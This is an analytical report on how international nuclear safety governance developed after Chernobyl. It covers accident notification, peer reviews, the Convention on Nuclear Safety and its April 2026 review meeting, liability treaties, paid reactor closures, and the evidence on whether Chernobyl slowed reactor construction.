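On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. The defence ministry said there had been an accident with a liquid-fuelled rocket engine and that radiation levels were normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice on its website about a brief rise in radiation, then deleted it. Two days after the explosion Rosatom confirmed that its staff had been working on an "isotope power source". Russia is not known to have sent a formal notice to other governments or the IAEA.

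Sensors abroad provided only partial information. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban (CTBTO) detected the blast, and Norway found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not link them to the blast. Several of the CTBTO's radiation stations inside Russia stopped sending data in the following days. Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary, and at least two of the stations later resumed. In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from an earlier test.

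Whether the mandatory duty to give notice applied depends on which account is correct. The duty covers any reactor, including a military one, so it could apply to the missile the Americans described. A radioactive power source for a weapon probably falls outside the list. In either case, no measurement abroad showed a danger to health. Russia's stronger commitment was Shcherbina's political promise of 1986, which also covered weapons. If material did cross the border in 2019, Russia gave no warning despite that promise.

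### Reporting in wartime

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the question of who must report an accident at an occupied nuclear plant, which the convention's drafters had not settled. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site for five weeks and have held the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. The convention requires the state with "jurisdiction or control" over a facility to warn of an accident there. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has legal jurisdiction and Russia has physical control, so there is a good argument that both must report an accident. They are also likely to disagree about who caused it.

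The IAEA has responded by keeping its own staff at Ukraine's nuclear sites, including Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl. It says USIE carried more than 220 posts about Ukraine between July 2024 and June 2025, compared with 35 events that states reported in the ordinary way.

On 14 February 2025 a drone hit the steel shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor and started a fire. The IAEA's team at the site heard the explosion shortly before 2 a.m., and the IAEA issued a public statement the same day, which the Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience* reprints. Radiation stayed at its usual level. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In December 2025 the IAEA found that the damaged shelter could no longer do its main job of confining radioactive material. Since no radioactive material had escaped, the mandatory duty to give notice probably never arose.

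Iran is a less encouraging example. In March 2026, during military operations there, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that the emergency centre had been trying to contact the Iranian nuclear regulator "with no response so far" (IAEA (2026)). But he also reported that neighbouring countries had detected no increase in radiation and that there was no indication that a nuclear facility had been struck. In June the centre was still staffed around the clock and experts were on standby to travel to the region, according to a later statement he made to the board (IAEA (2026)).

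### Do sensors now matter more than the duty to tell?

Radiation monitors outside a country can probably reveal an accident that its government wants to hide. They exposed the ruthenium release and provided some reassurance when Iran's regulator did not answer. Coverage has also improved. By June 2025, 54 states were sharing data through the IAEA's International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS), which maps readings from fixed stations. The 1986 convention does not require them to share this data, as HSToday points out. During the Fukushima accident, the IAEA received no official monitoring data from countries other than Japan until 22 March, 11 days after the earthquake, although 37 eventually contributed.

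A sensor usually detects an accident only after radioactive material has reached it, which may be too late to give iodine or bring cattle indoors. It cannot detect that a reactor has lost its cooling water and may explode in three hours. Finding the source can take weeks, and a government can switch off the monitoring stations on its own territory. Russia denied any accident after the ruthenium release. If it knew about the release, it must have expected foreign laboratories to notice, which should in theory have encouraged it to speak first. The denial had few consequences for Russia because nobody outside the country had suffered measurable harm.

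Defenders of the regime can point to its routine use. Energy Jobline (2026), which reprints an IAEA article, counts more than 1,500 users of the agency's emergency systems in 173 member states, and praises governments that give prompt notice even when there is no danger to the public. In November 2026, Mexico reported the theft of medical isotopes from a vehicle on the IAEA's public list of events within three days. It rated the theft level 1, and the convention did not require a report. On this view, officials who regularly exchange messages about stolen sources and overexposed workers will know what to do when a reactor fails, and Fukushima is the best evidence for this.

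The figures partly support this argument. In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. It learned of some of these from news reports and earthquake alerts, so the total is not a count of voluntary notices. Many of the reports were also easy for governments to make, and countries with open regulators would probably have published the information anyway. By the test of depth, the routine system has made the most difference to governments that were willing to talk but lacked a reliable way to do so. The system had been operating for about 30 years when the ruthenium cloud appeared, and the government responsible still did not come forward.

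## How do nuclear safety reviews work, and do they bind anyone?

The 1986 conventions apply after an accident has happened. To prevent accidents, governments and nuclear companies came to rely on peer review, in which experts from other plants or countries examine a plant, a regulator or a government's report on its own safety. The IAEA visits plants by invitation, the companies that run plants review one another in confidence, and governments question each other under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Of these three arrangements, only the 1994 convention creates legal duties, the firmest of which are to report and attend meetings. No reviewer can order anyone to repair or close a reactor. The reviews have probably improved the daily running of many plants, but they did not lead Japan to correct the weaknesses behind the Fukushima accident.

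### Visits by invitation

The IAEA calls its visits to power plants Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions. It set up the programme in 1982, after Three Mile Island, and sent the first team to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. The IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* (2021) describes the steps:

1. The host government writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months ahead and names the plant. The plant, its owner or the national regulator agrees to pay, although IAEA aid money can cover some missions.
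2. About a year ahead, IAEA staff spend two to four days at the plant and settle with its managers what the team will examine. The plant then assesses itself and sends the team a package of documents.
3. Two or three IAEA staff and 10 to 13 outside experts come for about three weeks. They read documents, interview staff and spend more than half of the review watching people work.
4. The team compares what it has seen with the IAEA's safety standards. It makes recommendations where the plant falls short of them, and suggestions where the plant could do better. The managers hear about problems daily and discuss the findings before the team leaves.
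5. The report goes to the IAEA, the plant's owner and the national regulator. After 90 days the restriction lapses, unless the host government objects.
6. About 18 months later, a smaller team returns for a week to check progress.

Plant managers who ignore the findings face no penalty. The second team reports the lack of progress, which may embarrass the managers or give the national regulator a reason to act, but the host government can keep that report private too.

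After Chernobyl, Blix planned to raise the number of missions from about three a year to 12 in 1987 and 20 by 1988. The programme grew, but it averaged only about six missions a year up to 2004 and five a year afterwards. By the team's own count, a mission to Japan in November 2004 was the 127th, and the total had reached 211 by October 2021. Governments also use the service very unevenly. France had hosted 32 missions by 2021, while the United States, which has many more reactors, had hosted nine and India one.

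The IAEA's main evidence that the missions work comes from return visits. In 93 of these between 2001 and 2018, teams found that plants had resolved more than 97 percent of the original findings or were making satisfactory progress on them. In a separate analysis of 35 return visits from 2012 to 2018, the IAEA put the figure at over 95 percent.

These figures show that plants take the advice seriously, but they are a poor measure of how much safer the plants became. They combine finished work with work still under way, and they count a missing valve label the same as an inadequate sea wall. They also cover only plants whose governments wanted a visit. The IAEA points out that an OSART mission doesn't try to judge a plant's overall safety. It mainly examines a plant's operation rather than its design, so a standard mission to Chernobyl in 1985 could easily have missed the fault in the control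 rods. Some later missions to Soviet-designed reactors also examined the design.

### Reviews among companies

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island, because they realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. INPO's teams visit each American plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are not public, but the companies' chief executives see them, and the industry's shared insurer considers them when setting premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore loses standing among the other companies and pays more for insurance.

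The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this arrangement in the 1980s. INPO had privately criticised the plant for several years, but its owner did little in response. In March 1987 the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing judgement of its management, and its two most senior executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, and argues that the institute's influence depended partly on having the NRC behind it.

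In May 1989 nuclear operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on INPO's model. Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant belongs to it. A company arranges a review through one of WANO's regional centres, and engineers and managers from other companies, many of them foreign, spend two or three weeks at the plant. They see much the same things as an OSART team, but their report goes to the plant's owner and stays confidential. WANO tried out these reviews in 1991 and formally adopted them in 1993. In 2003 they were still voluntary and their findings only advice, as the international lawyer Günther Handl noted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 72*. After Fukushima, WANO's members agreed that reviews would be more frequent, about one every four years, and would cover preparations for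 severe accidents.

There is a good case for confidentiality, since managers are more likely to admit problems to another plant's engineers if the press won't report them. But it also keeps neighbouring governments and the public from knowing whether a plant has acted on the advice. WANO can pressure a company through its other members, but no worldwide regulator backs it the way the NRC backs INPO in the United States.

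American plants provide the best performance data. Around 1980 the average American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year and produced less than 60 percent of the electricity it could have. By the early 2000s it had less than one unexpected shutdown a year and produced about 90 percent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so do tougher regulation, longer experience and electricity markets that rewarded reliable plants. Reliable reactors also aren't necessarily ready for a rare disaster. Japanese reactors had some of the lowest rates of unexpected shutdown in the world before the Fukushima accident in 2011.

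### A treaty without penalties

Some experts had proposed a convention on nuclear safety as early as the 1960s, but an international conference did not call for a treaty until five years after Chernobyl. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety three years later, in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. Some had wanted it to cover all types of nuclear installation and radioactive waste, but the agreed treaty covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. It does not apply to military reactors, including those that make plutonium for weapons.

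The convention requires each government to have nuclear safety laws and a regulator, and to make sure plants have enough money, trained staff and emergency plans. Its language is weaker where compliance would be expensive. Under Article 6, a government must make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to an existing plant. If it cannot make the plant safe, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects. A government that needed the electricity could therefore keep a dangerous reactor running for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

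The drafters called the treaty an "incentive convention", a term that had no precise meaning in law, according to three IAEA lawyers in the collection from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency. In place of penalties, its main instrument is a review that normally takes place every three years. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the latest one shows how it works:

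1. Each government had to submit a report on its own nuclear safety by 1 September 2025.
2. Other governments read the reports and had until 15 December to send written questions. Answers were due by 16 March 2026.
3. From 13 to 24 April, delegates met in Vienna. They divided into seven country groups, each of which included countries with large nuclear industries and countries with none. Each country presented its report to its group and took more questions.
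4. Each group agreed by consensus on a review of every country, listing good practices, challenges and suggestions.
5. The full meeting adopted a summary, also by consensus. Governments should explain in their next reports what they have done about the challenges.

The delegates rely on a government's written report and its answers to questions. They do not inspect anything, and their group discussions are confidential. Industry often helps governments prepare and present the reports. For example, the NRC and INPO jointly wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), and an executive of EDF, which runs France's reactors, helped present the French report.

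A government that ignores a challenge may have to explain itself again at the next meeting, but the convention provides no other consequence. The meeting does not declare individual countries in breach. If two governments disagree about what the convention requires, their only recourse under it is to consult each other at one of its meetings.

### Did the critics underestimate it?

Lawyers have disagreed about this design from the start, as Handl describes in the Nuclear Law Bulletin. Pelzer was among those who welcomed the convention as a major achievement. Others complained of its "inward-looking, insular character", and Katia Boustany treated it and a similar 1997 treaty on nuclear waste as prime examples of legal evasion. Handl partly defends the convention. It refers to international safety guidelines, and most governments already follow many of the IAEA's standards. If governments keep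 judging one another's reports against those advisory standards, the standards could in time become binding in practice.

This depends on governments being willing to question one another firmly, and they have reason not to, since each will face questions in turn. The treaty's members tried to guard against leniency by mixing countries with and without reactors in each group, and by recommending that countries change groups from time to time. Handl suspects that an unstated purpose of this recommendation is to keep the members of a group from becoming too friendly.

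Handl considered other weaknesses harder to fix. Governments write their own reports and can withhold information as confidential. Environmental groups and other private organisations cannot attend, and by 2003 the only outside body admitted as an observer was the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Every substantive decision needs consensus, so any one government can block it. Handl therefore judged the process "hostage" to each member's goodwill and thought it was too early to tell whether it would work.

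The IAEA lawyers replied in 2006 that experience had shown this pessimism was "ill-founded". They pointed out that about three times as many delegates came to the second review meeting, in 2002, as to the first, in 1999. More governments were publishing their reports and their answers to questions. By 2005 every state with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, and the members had concluded that every member at that year's meeting was complying with the treaty. The lawyers also argued that writing a report is useful in itself, because officials have to examine their whole system and decide what needs to change.

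That last argument is the strongest, since it does not depend on foreign governments being tough. The others mostly show that governments took part. A finding that everyone complied means little when the duties are so flexible, and George Downs and colleagues warned against relying on this kind of evidence. Handl also cites later work by Downs and others on treaties that start with a wide membership, mild duties and little enforcement, in the hope that members will accept more over time. On average, cooperation under these treaties had deepened less than under others. Japan belonged to the convention and took part in the 2005 review, six years before the Fukushima accident.

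### What reviewers missed in Japan

Japan hosted five OSART missions before 2011, though apparently none at Fukushima Daiichi. In June 2007 it also invited the IAEA to review its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), as this type of review is called, examines a country's nuclear laws and the body that enforces them rather than a single plant. Ten senior experts from nine countries, along with two IAEA staff, spent six days on the review.

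The summary in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) is mostly complimentary. The review team found a "comprehensive" legal framework and praised NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, for investigating major events thoroughly. Its priorities for improvement included clarifying how NISA's role differed from the Nuclear Safety Commission's and having NISA pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents. The team also wanted NISA's relations with industry to be frank "yet formal". The IAEA describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from one another, and as "neither an inspection nor an audit".

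After the Fukushima accident, the Kyiv Post reported that Japan had ignored a 2007 call from the IAEA for a more powerful and independent regulator. The summary of the 2007 review contains nothing nearly that strong, and such a change is not among its five priorities. *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the IAEA's study of the accident, says that the review team commended Japan for updating its arrangements. There is better evidence that Japan ignored advice about inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, told the Associated Press in 2016 that the team had raised a problem with the inspection system and that Japan had never acted on it.

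The most dangerous weakness was the height of the sea wall. According to the Taipei Times (2012), the wall at Fukushima Daiichi could withstand a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the tsunami that struck in March 2011 was more than 13 metres high. A wave of similar height hit the Onagawa plant, which belonged to a different company and was much closer to the centre of the earthquake. Its wall was nearly 14 metres high, and the plant survived.

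In 2008, engineers at Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site and warned the company. TEPCO commissioned more research and did not give NISA this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The International Business Times, quoting the IAEA's study of the accident, reported that TEPCO took no temporary precautions when its estimates rose, and that NISA did not require any.

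A visiting team would have had little chance of finding this out. The 2007 review came before the calculation, and reviewers depend heavily on documents and self-assessments from their hosts. They could have asked harder questions about who checked TEPCO's assumptions, but a tougher report would still have gone to the same officials. Japanese inquiries later concluded that the regulators were too close to TEPCO and that both had ignored safety standards and recommendations, including some from the IAEA.

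Japan did act on the advice about inspections after it replaced NISA with the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. An IAEA team returned in January 2016 and again found that inspectors lacked freedom. Its leader argued that they should be able to go where they wanted at any time, and the authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by the next visit, in 2020, Japanese inspectors had the right to enter nuclear facilities unannounced. The IAEA found significant progress overall.

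The Japanese government left the problem alone for years, then dealt with it within four years of the second review. The advice had hardly changed, but the accident had discredited the old system, and the new regulator wanted stronger powers. Peer review is probably most useful in these conditions, because it can give reformers inside a country a detailed plan and some outside support but cannot replace them.

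### Switzerland's attempt to make the treaty stricter

After Fukushima, governments also had a chance to tighten the convention. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to Article 18, which covers the design and construction of nuclear plants. At the next review meeting, in spring 2014, two-thirds of the members present and voting agreed to hold a special conference on it.

The proposal divided the United States and several European governments. Everyone agreed that safety should improve, but opponents considered the choice of measures a matter of "national sovereignty", according to a diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*. A working group met at least eight times under Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, but could not agree on the amendment. The members instead adopted a political statement at the conference in Vienna on 9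 February 2015. Both texts are in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015).

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | Political commitment, to guide governments "as appropriate" |
| New plants | Prevent accidents, and avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time | Prevent accidents, limit such releases, and avoid releases that come early or are large enough to require long-term protection |
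| Existing plants | The same objectives apply, and governments must make suitable improvements | Regular safety assessments, and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time |

The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, diplomats told Reuters (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). American officials argued that ratification by national parliaments would take years and distract governments from getting every country to participate fully in the reviews. Some diplomats feared that a stricter treaty would deter countries already reluctant to be reviewed. Critics of the amendment also pointed out that the American nuclear industry had spent billions of dollars on improvements since Fukushima.

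Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, thought the opposition was mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants. He still called the declaration a success for Switzerland in ENSI's own account, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

Cost is a more convincing explanation than delay for why governments dropped the amendment. The declaration and the amendment differ most in their provisions for existing plants, where improvements are most expensive. The worry about delay was reasonable, since an amendment could take effect only after three-quarters of the members ratified it, but governments could have adopted the declaration at once and the amendment alongside it.

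The convention's rules would have allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the amendment, but the members chose to proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. An amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, and Grossi told the members that such a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss. A divided treaty might have weakened the reviews, but it would also have shown which governments were prepared to bind themselves. In July 2014, the European Union had already made very similar objectives binding on its members, which share a court that can enforce them.

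### The review meeting of April 2026

The tenth review meeting took place forty years after Chernobyl. The convention had 98 members, including the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), and 87 attended. Thirteen members submitted no report, and another 11 submitted theirs late. Members sent one another 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered, but 33 members asked none.

Most of the poor participation does little direct harm, because none of the 13 members that failed to submit a report has a nuclear power plant. Other gaps are more worrying. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, submitted its report late. Bangladesh, which was building its first nuclear plant, did not answer the questions it was asked. Iran, which has a working reactor at Bushehr, does not belong to the convention, although it invited an OSART mission in 2018.

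The groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. They also recorded 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance, so compliments slightly outnumbered criticisms. France received more than 240 questions. According to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French regulator ASNR, France's group credited the country with one good practice and nine areas of good performance. It also raised two issues: how the regulator would handle several applications for new reactors at once, and whether existing reactors could run for more than 60 years. Both are serious questions, but the regulator already had to answer them. The groups differed in how they judged countries, despite new checklists meant to make them consistent.

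Openness had improved less than the IAEA lawyers had hoped in 2006. Only 12 members had put their reports on the IAEA's public website by the time of the meeting, though some had published them at home. The IAEA will post the rest 90 days after the meeting unless a government objects to the release of its own report. The members also agreed that their reports, which each government had written about itself, confirmed "continued alignment" with the principles of the Vienna Declaration.

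The war in Ukraine took up much of the final discussion. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) accused Russia of preventing Ukraine from regulating the Zaporizhzhia plant and so from meeting all its duties under the convention. The agreed summary states only that one member could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. That passage names neither Ukraine nor Russia, and a footnote records that some members disagreed. Grossi had asked delegates to leave political disputes to other forums and concentrate on technical matters. That may have helped them agree on a summary, but it left them with little to say about the Zaporizhzhia plant, where a foreign army was the main danger to safety.

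## Who paid, and what got unsafe reactors closed?

Countries outside the Soviet Union paid for their own losses from Chernobyl. Governments later improved the law on compensation, but a Finnish farmer harmed by an accident at a Russian reactor would still have no claim under it. Outsiders had more success in getting reactors closed, by offering governments something they wanted. Western aid helped to close the Chernobyl plant in 2000, and three countries shut eight other Soviet-designed reactors to join the European Union (EU). Russia still runs seven reactors of the type used at Chernobyl, known as RBMKs.

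### Losses abroad

Western Europe's losses fell mostly on farmers and on the governments that compensated them. West Germany paid its farmers under its own atomic energy law. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last controls until 2012.

The Soviet government had a legal argument for refusing to pay. It had joined neither of the two treaties that governed compensation for nuclear accidents, the Paris Convention of 1960 for Western Europe and the Vienna Convention of 1963 for the wider world. The 1979 air pollution convention set no rule on liability. Soviet officials also argued that the fallout had done no harm abroad and that foreign governments had restricted food more than necessary.

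The complaint about food had some basis. Limits on radioactivity in milk varied widely, so some of the losses came from strict rules rather than dangerous food. But caution was reasonable while Moscow was withholding information about the release.

A foreign government could still have based a claim on the principle in the Trail Smelter case, but the Soviet Union accepted no court's jurisdiction over such claims. Several governments reserved the right to claim compensation, though none did. Those with reactors of their own may not have wanted to set a precedent.

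The Soviet Union and its successor states bore the heaviest costs. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, put the emergency response and later decontamination at $68 billion in 2019 prices. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, puts all cleanup and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars. Belarus had no nuclear power plant at the time but received about 70 percent of the fallout, according to Makarin and colleagues. Spending on Chernobyl took up 22 percent of the Belarusian national budget in 1991 and 6 percent in 2002.

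### What a neighbour could claim today

Under both liability treaties, the reactor's operator must pay for the damage even if it was not at fault, but usually only up to a limit. Victims normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. In 1986 each treaty protected only people in its own member states. The Joint Protocol of September 1988 let victims in a member state of one treaty claim from an operator in a member state of the other, if both states had joined the protocol.

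In 1997 governments amended the Vienna Convention. They raised the minimum liability from $5 million, a sum tied to the 1963 gold price, to about $400 million. They also gave people 30 years rather than ten to claim for injury, and let claims cover the cost of restoring the environment and of measures to prevent harm. A separate treaty that year, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, provided for extra compensation from member governments and reserved half of it for victims outside the country of the accident. It did not take effect until 2015. Members of the Paris Convention agreed in 2004 to raise their minimum to €700 million, but that change did not take effect until 2022.

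The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency wrote in 2006 that these reforms had created "a new global regime". That was generous, because states could choose which treaties to join. Russia joined the original Vienna Convention in 2005 but not the Joint Protocol or the 1997 amendments, and China long stayed outside all of them. What a victim can claim therefore depends on where the accident happens:

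- German victims of an accident in France could claim under the Paris Convention, with at least €700 million available from the operator.
- Polish victims of an accident in Russia could claim under the original Vienna Convention, but would have to do so in Russian courts.
- Finnish victims of an accident in Russia would have no treaty claim, because Finland belongs to the Paris Convention and Russia has not joined the protocol that links the two systems. The Leningrad plant, with two working RBMKs, lies just across the Gulf of Finland.

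Even the improved treaties exempt the operator if armed conflict directly caused the accident. If shelling caused a release at Zaporizhzhia, neighbouring governments would have to rely on general international law and find a court that the responsible state accepts, as they would have had to in 1986.

### Paying Ukraine to close Chernobyl

The other three reactors at Chernobyl were back in service by the end of 1987. Ukraine's parliament voted in 1991 to close the plant within two years, then reversed the decision in 1993 because the country was short of electricity and could not pay for Russian gas.

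By then Western governments had begun to pay for safety in the region. At their Munich summit in July 1992, leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies agreed on a programme to improve how Soviet-designed plants were run, make urgent repairs and strengthen regulators. They wanted the least safe reactors to close once other electricity was available. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments had founded to help former communist countries build market economies, opened the Nuclear Safety Account in 1993 to manage some of the money.

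Grants from the account came with conditions. Bulgaria received about 24 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for its Kozloduy plant in 1993, and agreed to close the four oldest reactors by the end of 1998 if it had replacement power. It was still running all four in 2002. Lithuania received about 33 million ecus for Ignalina in 1994, and promised to close each reactor when its fuel channels wore out rather than replace the channels. These were small sums for governments that depended heavily on the plants, and the conditions left room for delay.

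The offer to Ukraine was larger. In December 1995 Ukraine, the G7 and the European Commission signed a memorandum under which Ukraine would close Chernobyl by 2000, in return for about $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion in loans. A fire had already shut down the second reactor in 1991. Ukraine closed the first in November 1996 and the third, the last still running, on 15 December 2000.

Ukraine also wanted Western loans to finish two newer reactors, at Khmelnitsky and Rivne, whose electricity would replace Chernobyl's. The EBRD approved $215 million a week before Chernobyl closed, but Ukraine rejected the terms the following year. It finished both reactors in 2004, largely with its own and Russian money. The agreement to close Chernobyl therefore removed a dangerous type of reactor without changing Ukraine's commitment to nuclear power.

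### Closure as the price of joining the EU

The EU had much more to offer than the Nuclear Safety Account. It insisted that three countries applying for membership close eight reactors it considered too expensive to bring up to Western standards, and wrote the closure dates into their accession treaties. Two were RBMKs, and the other six were an early Soviet water-cooled type without a full containment building.

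| State | Reactors closed | What the state received |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Chernobyl 1 (1996) and 3 (2000) | A promise of about $2.3 billion in grants and loans |
| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 (2004) and 2 (2009) | EU membership in 2004 and about €1.8 billion in related aid up to 2020 |
| Slovakia | Two at Bohunice (2006 and 2008) | EU membership in 2004 and about €0.8 billion |
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 and 2 (2002), 3 and 4 (2006) | EU membership in 2007 and about €1.2 billion |

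There is good evidence that Lithuania and Bulgaria would not have chosen to close their reactors on these dates. Ignalina supplied about 70 percent of Lithuania's electricity. In a referendum in October 2008, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep it running, though turnout was too low for the result to count. Bulgaria argued that it had made Kozloduy 3 and 4 safe, and could point to favourable peer reviews. It shut them hours before it joined the EU.

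These closures are among the strongest results of international pressure after Chernobyl, judged by depth. The dates were fixed, and anyone could check whether a reactor was running. But the EU could get closures only from countries that wanted to join. It offered Armenia about €100 million to close an ageing Soviet-designed reactor in an earthquake zone. Armenia had no prospect of membership and little other electricity, and it kept the reactor running.

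### Why Russia kept its RBMKs

Soon after the accident, Resources' *Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* predicted that the Soviet Union would probably not make fundamental design changes, because RBMKs produced more than half of its nuclear electricity. The Soviet Union did make substantial modifications, which are listed in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). Engineers added control rods, made the emergency shutdown faster, and put extra neutron absorbers in the core so that losing water affected the reaction less.

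The extra absorbers capture neutrons, so the reactors also needed richer fuel, in which 2.4 percent of the uranium is the easily split form. Csereklyei reports an IAEA warning that operators must not use the richer fuel simply to keep it in the reactor longer. Plutonium would then build up and bring back some of the instability that contributed to the accident. The modified reactors are safer, but they still depend heavily on competent staff and have no full containment building.

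Russia accepted about 75 million ecus from the Nuclear Safety Account in 1995 for work at three plants, but did not agree to fixed closing dates. It extended the lives of its RBMKs and has closed four since 2018, each after about 45 years. Hinderstein counted seven still running in April 2026, all in Russia. According to Crooked Timber's *Fifteen years after Fukushima*, Russia builds about one reactor a year at home, mainly to replace its RBMKs. Outsiders could pay for repairs, but they could offer Russia nothing it valued as much as the electricity.

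### Who pays for the shelter?

Securing the accident site has also depended on voluntary foreign money. In 1986 Soviet workers covered the wrecked fourth reactor with a concrete and steel sarcophagus, which soon began to deteriorate. The G7 agreed in 1997 to help Ukraine replace it, and the EBRD set up a fund that more than 40 governments, including Russia's, eventually paid into. In 2016 engineers slid a steel arch, the New Safe Confinement, over the sarcophagus. The arch should last 100 years. Hinderstein puts its cost at $2.6 billion, though that is closer to the cost of the whole project.

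In October 2026 the G7 promised €260 million to repair the damage from the drone strike of February 2025 (EBRD, 2026). According to the same announcement, the repairs need at least €500 million in total and should be finished by 2030 to limit corrosion of the steel. Donors have given more than €2.5 billion for Chernobyl since 1995, and the EBRD has contributed more than €700 million of its own money (EBRD, 2026).

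Fourteen countries and international organisations pledged €303 million at a conference in Paris on 9 November, according to the EBRD (2026). That total probably includes the G7's money, in which case the fund is still about €200 million short.

### Countries that stopped building

No treaty after Chernobyl limited the number of reactors a country could build. Some governments stopped building them of their own accord, most clearly Italy's. In November 1987, Italian voters repealed three legal provisions that supported nuclear power. The vote did not formally ban it, but the government treated the result as a rejection and closed the remaining reactors by 1990.

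Other governments reacted less strongly. Finland postponed plans for a new reactor and began building one in 2005. *Resources* had expected the strongest European reaction in Sweden, which already planned to give up nuclear power by 2010, but its government did not bring that date forward. In Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, public support for nuclear power fell sharply after Chernobyl. Hinderstein writes that phase-outs there were not firmly established until after Fukushima, although Belgium and Germany had both adopted phase-out plans earlier.

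The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016) counted 409 reactors that opened worldwide in the 32 years before the accident and 194 in the three decades after it. Reactors take years to build, so many of the 194 were already under construction in 1986. The totals also do not show why governments and companies started fewer new ones.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

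Writers often quote a more striking number. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, reports that countries were "more than 90 percent less likely" to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in construction worldwide. It does not name the study behind either figure. The paper warns of a similar backlash against AI.

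The most likely source is the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. His magazine article *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) describes a database of every nuclear power plant built between 1965 and 2000 and nearly 75 accidents. *Splitting Atoms* (2012), the full analysis, covers 129 countries and finds that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of nuclear plant construction, especially in democracies and in countries without nuclear power.

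Fuhrmann's model estimates the probability that a country builds reactors, not how many it builds, so a country that starts one counts the same as one that starts six. Most of the 129 countries had never built a reactor. Comparing the years before and after 1986 can also pick up changes that the model does not measure. Oil prices, for example, roughly halved early that year, which made nuclear power less attractive.

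Csereklyei measured how much nuclear generating capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for energy use and the capacity started the year before. The study found that Three Mile Island had no significant worldwide effect, which conflicts with the 72 percent figure. It did find a clear drop after Chernobyl. Using the usual conversion from logarithms, the main estimate implies that countries started about 56 percent less capacity than they otherwise would have, or about 42 percent less if the model includes a steady downward trend. Neither percentage is precise, because most countries started nothing in most years.

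The method may exaggerate the effect. For each country, Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of durations for the effects of three accidents and kept the one that fitted the data best, which makes it easier to find an effect that is not there. One result implies that a small reactor accident at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969 held back construction in China until 2004. Csereklyei calls some of these results "highly questionable". Csereklyei also found a large Chernobyl effect in France, where nuclear plants already supplied 65 to 70 percent of electricity and there was little need for more. There was no significant effect in Italy, probably because Italy had started so few reactors.

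### Cost, demand and politics

Reactor construction was slowing well before 1986. The economic research institute DIW Berlin dates the decline to 1975, and Csereklyei to 1977. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. In the United States, Hultman and Koomey found that 40 percent of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. No new American reactor project began for about 30 years after that accident, so Chernobyl cannot have caused the halt there.

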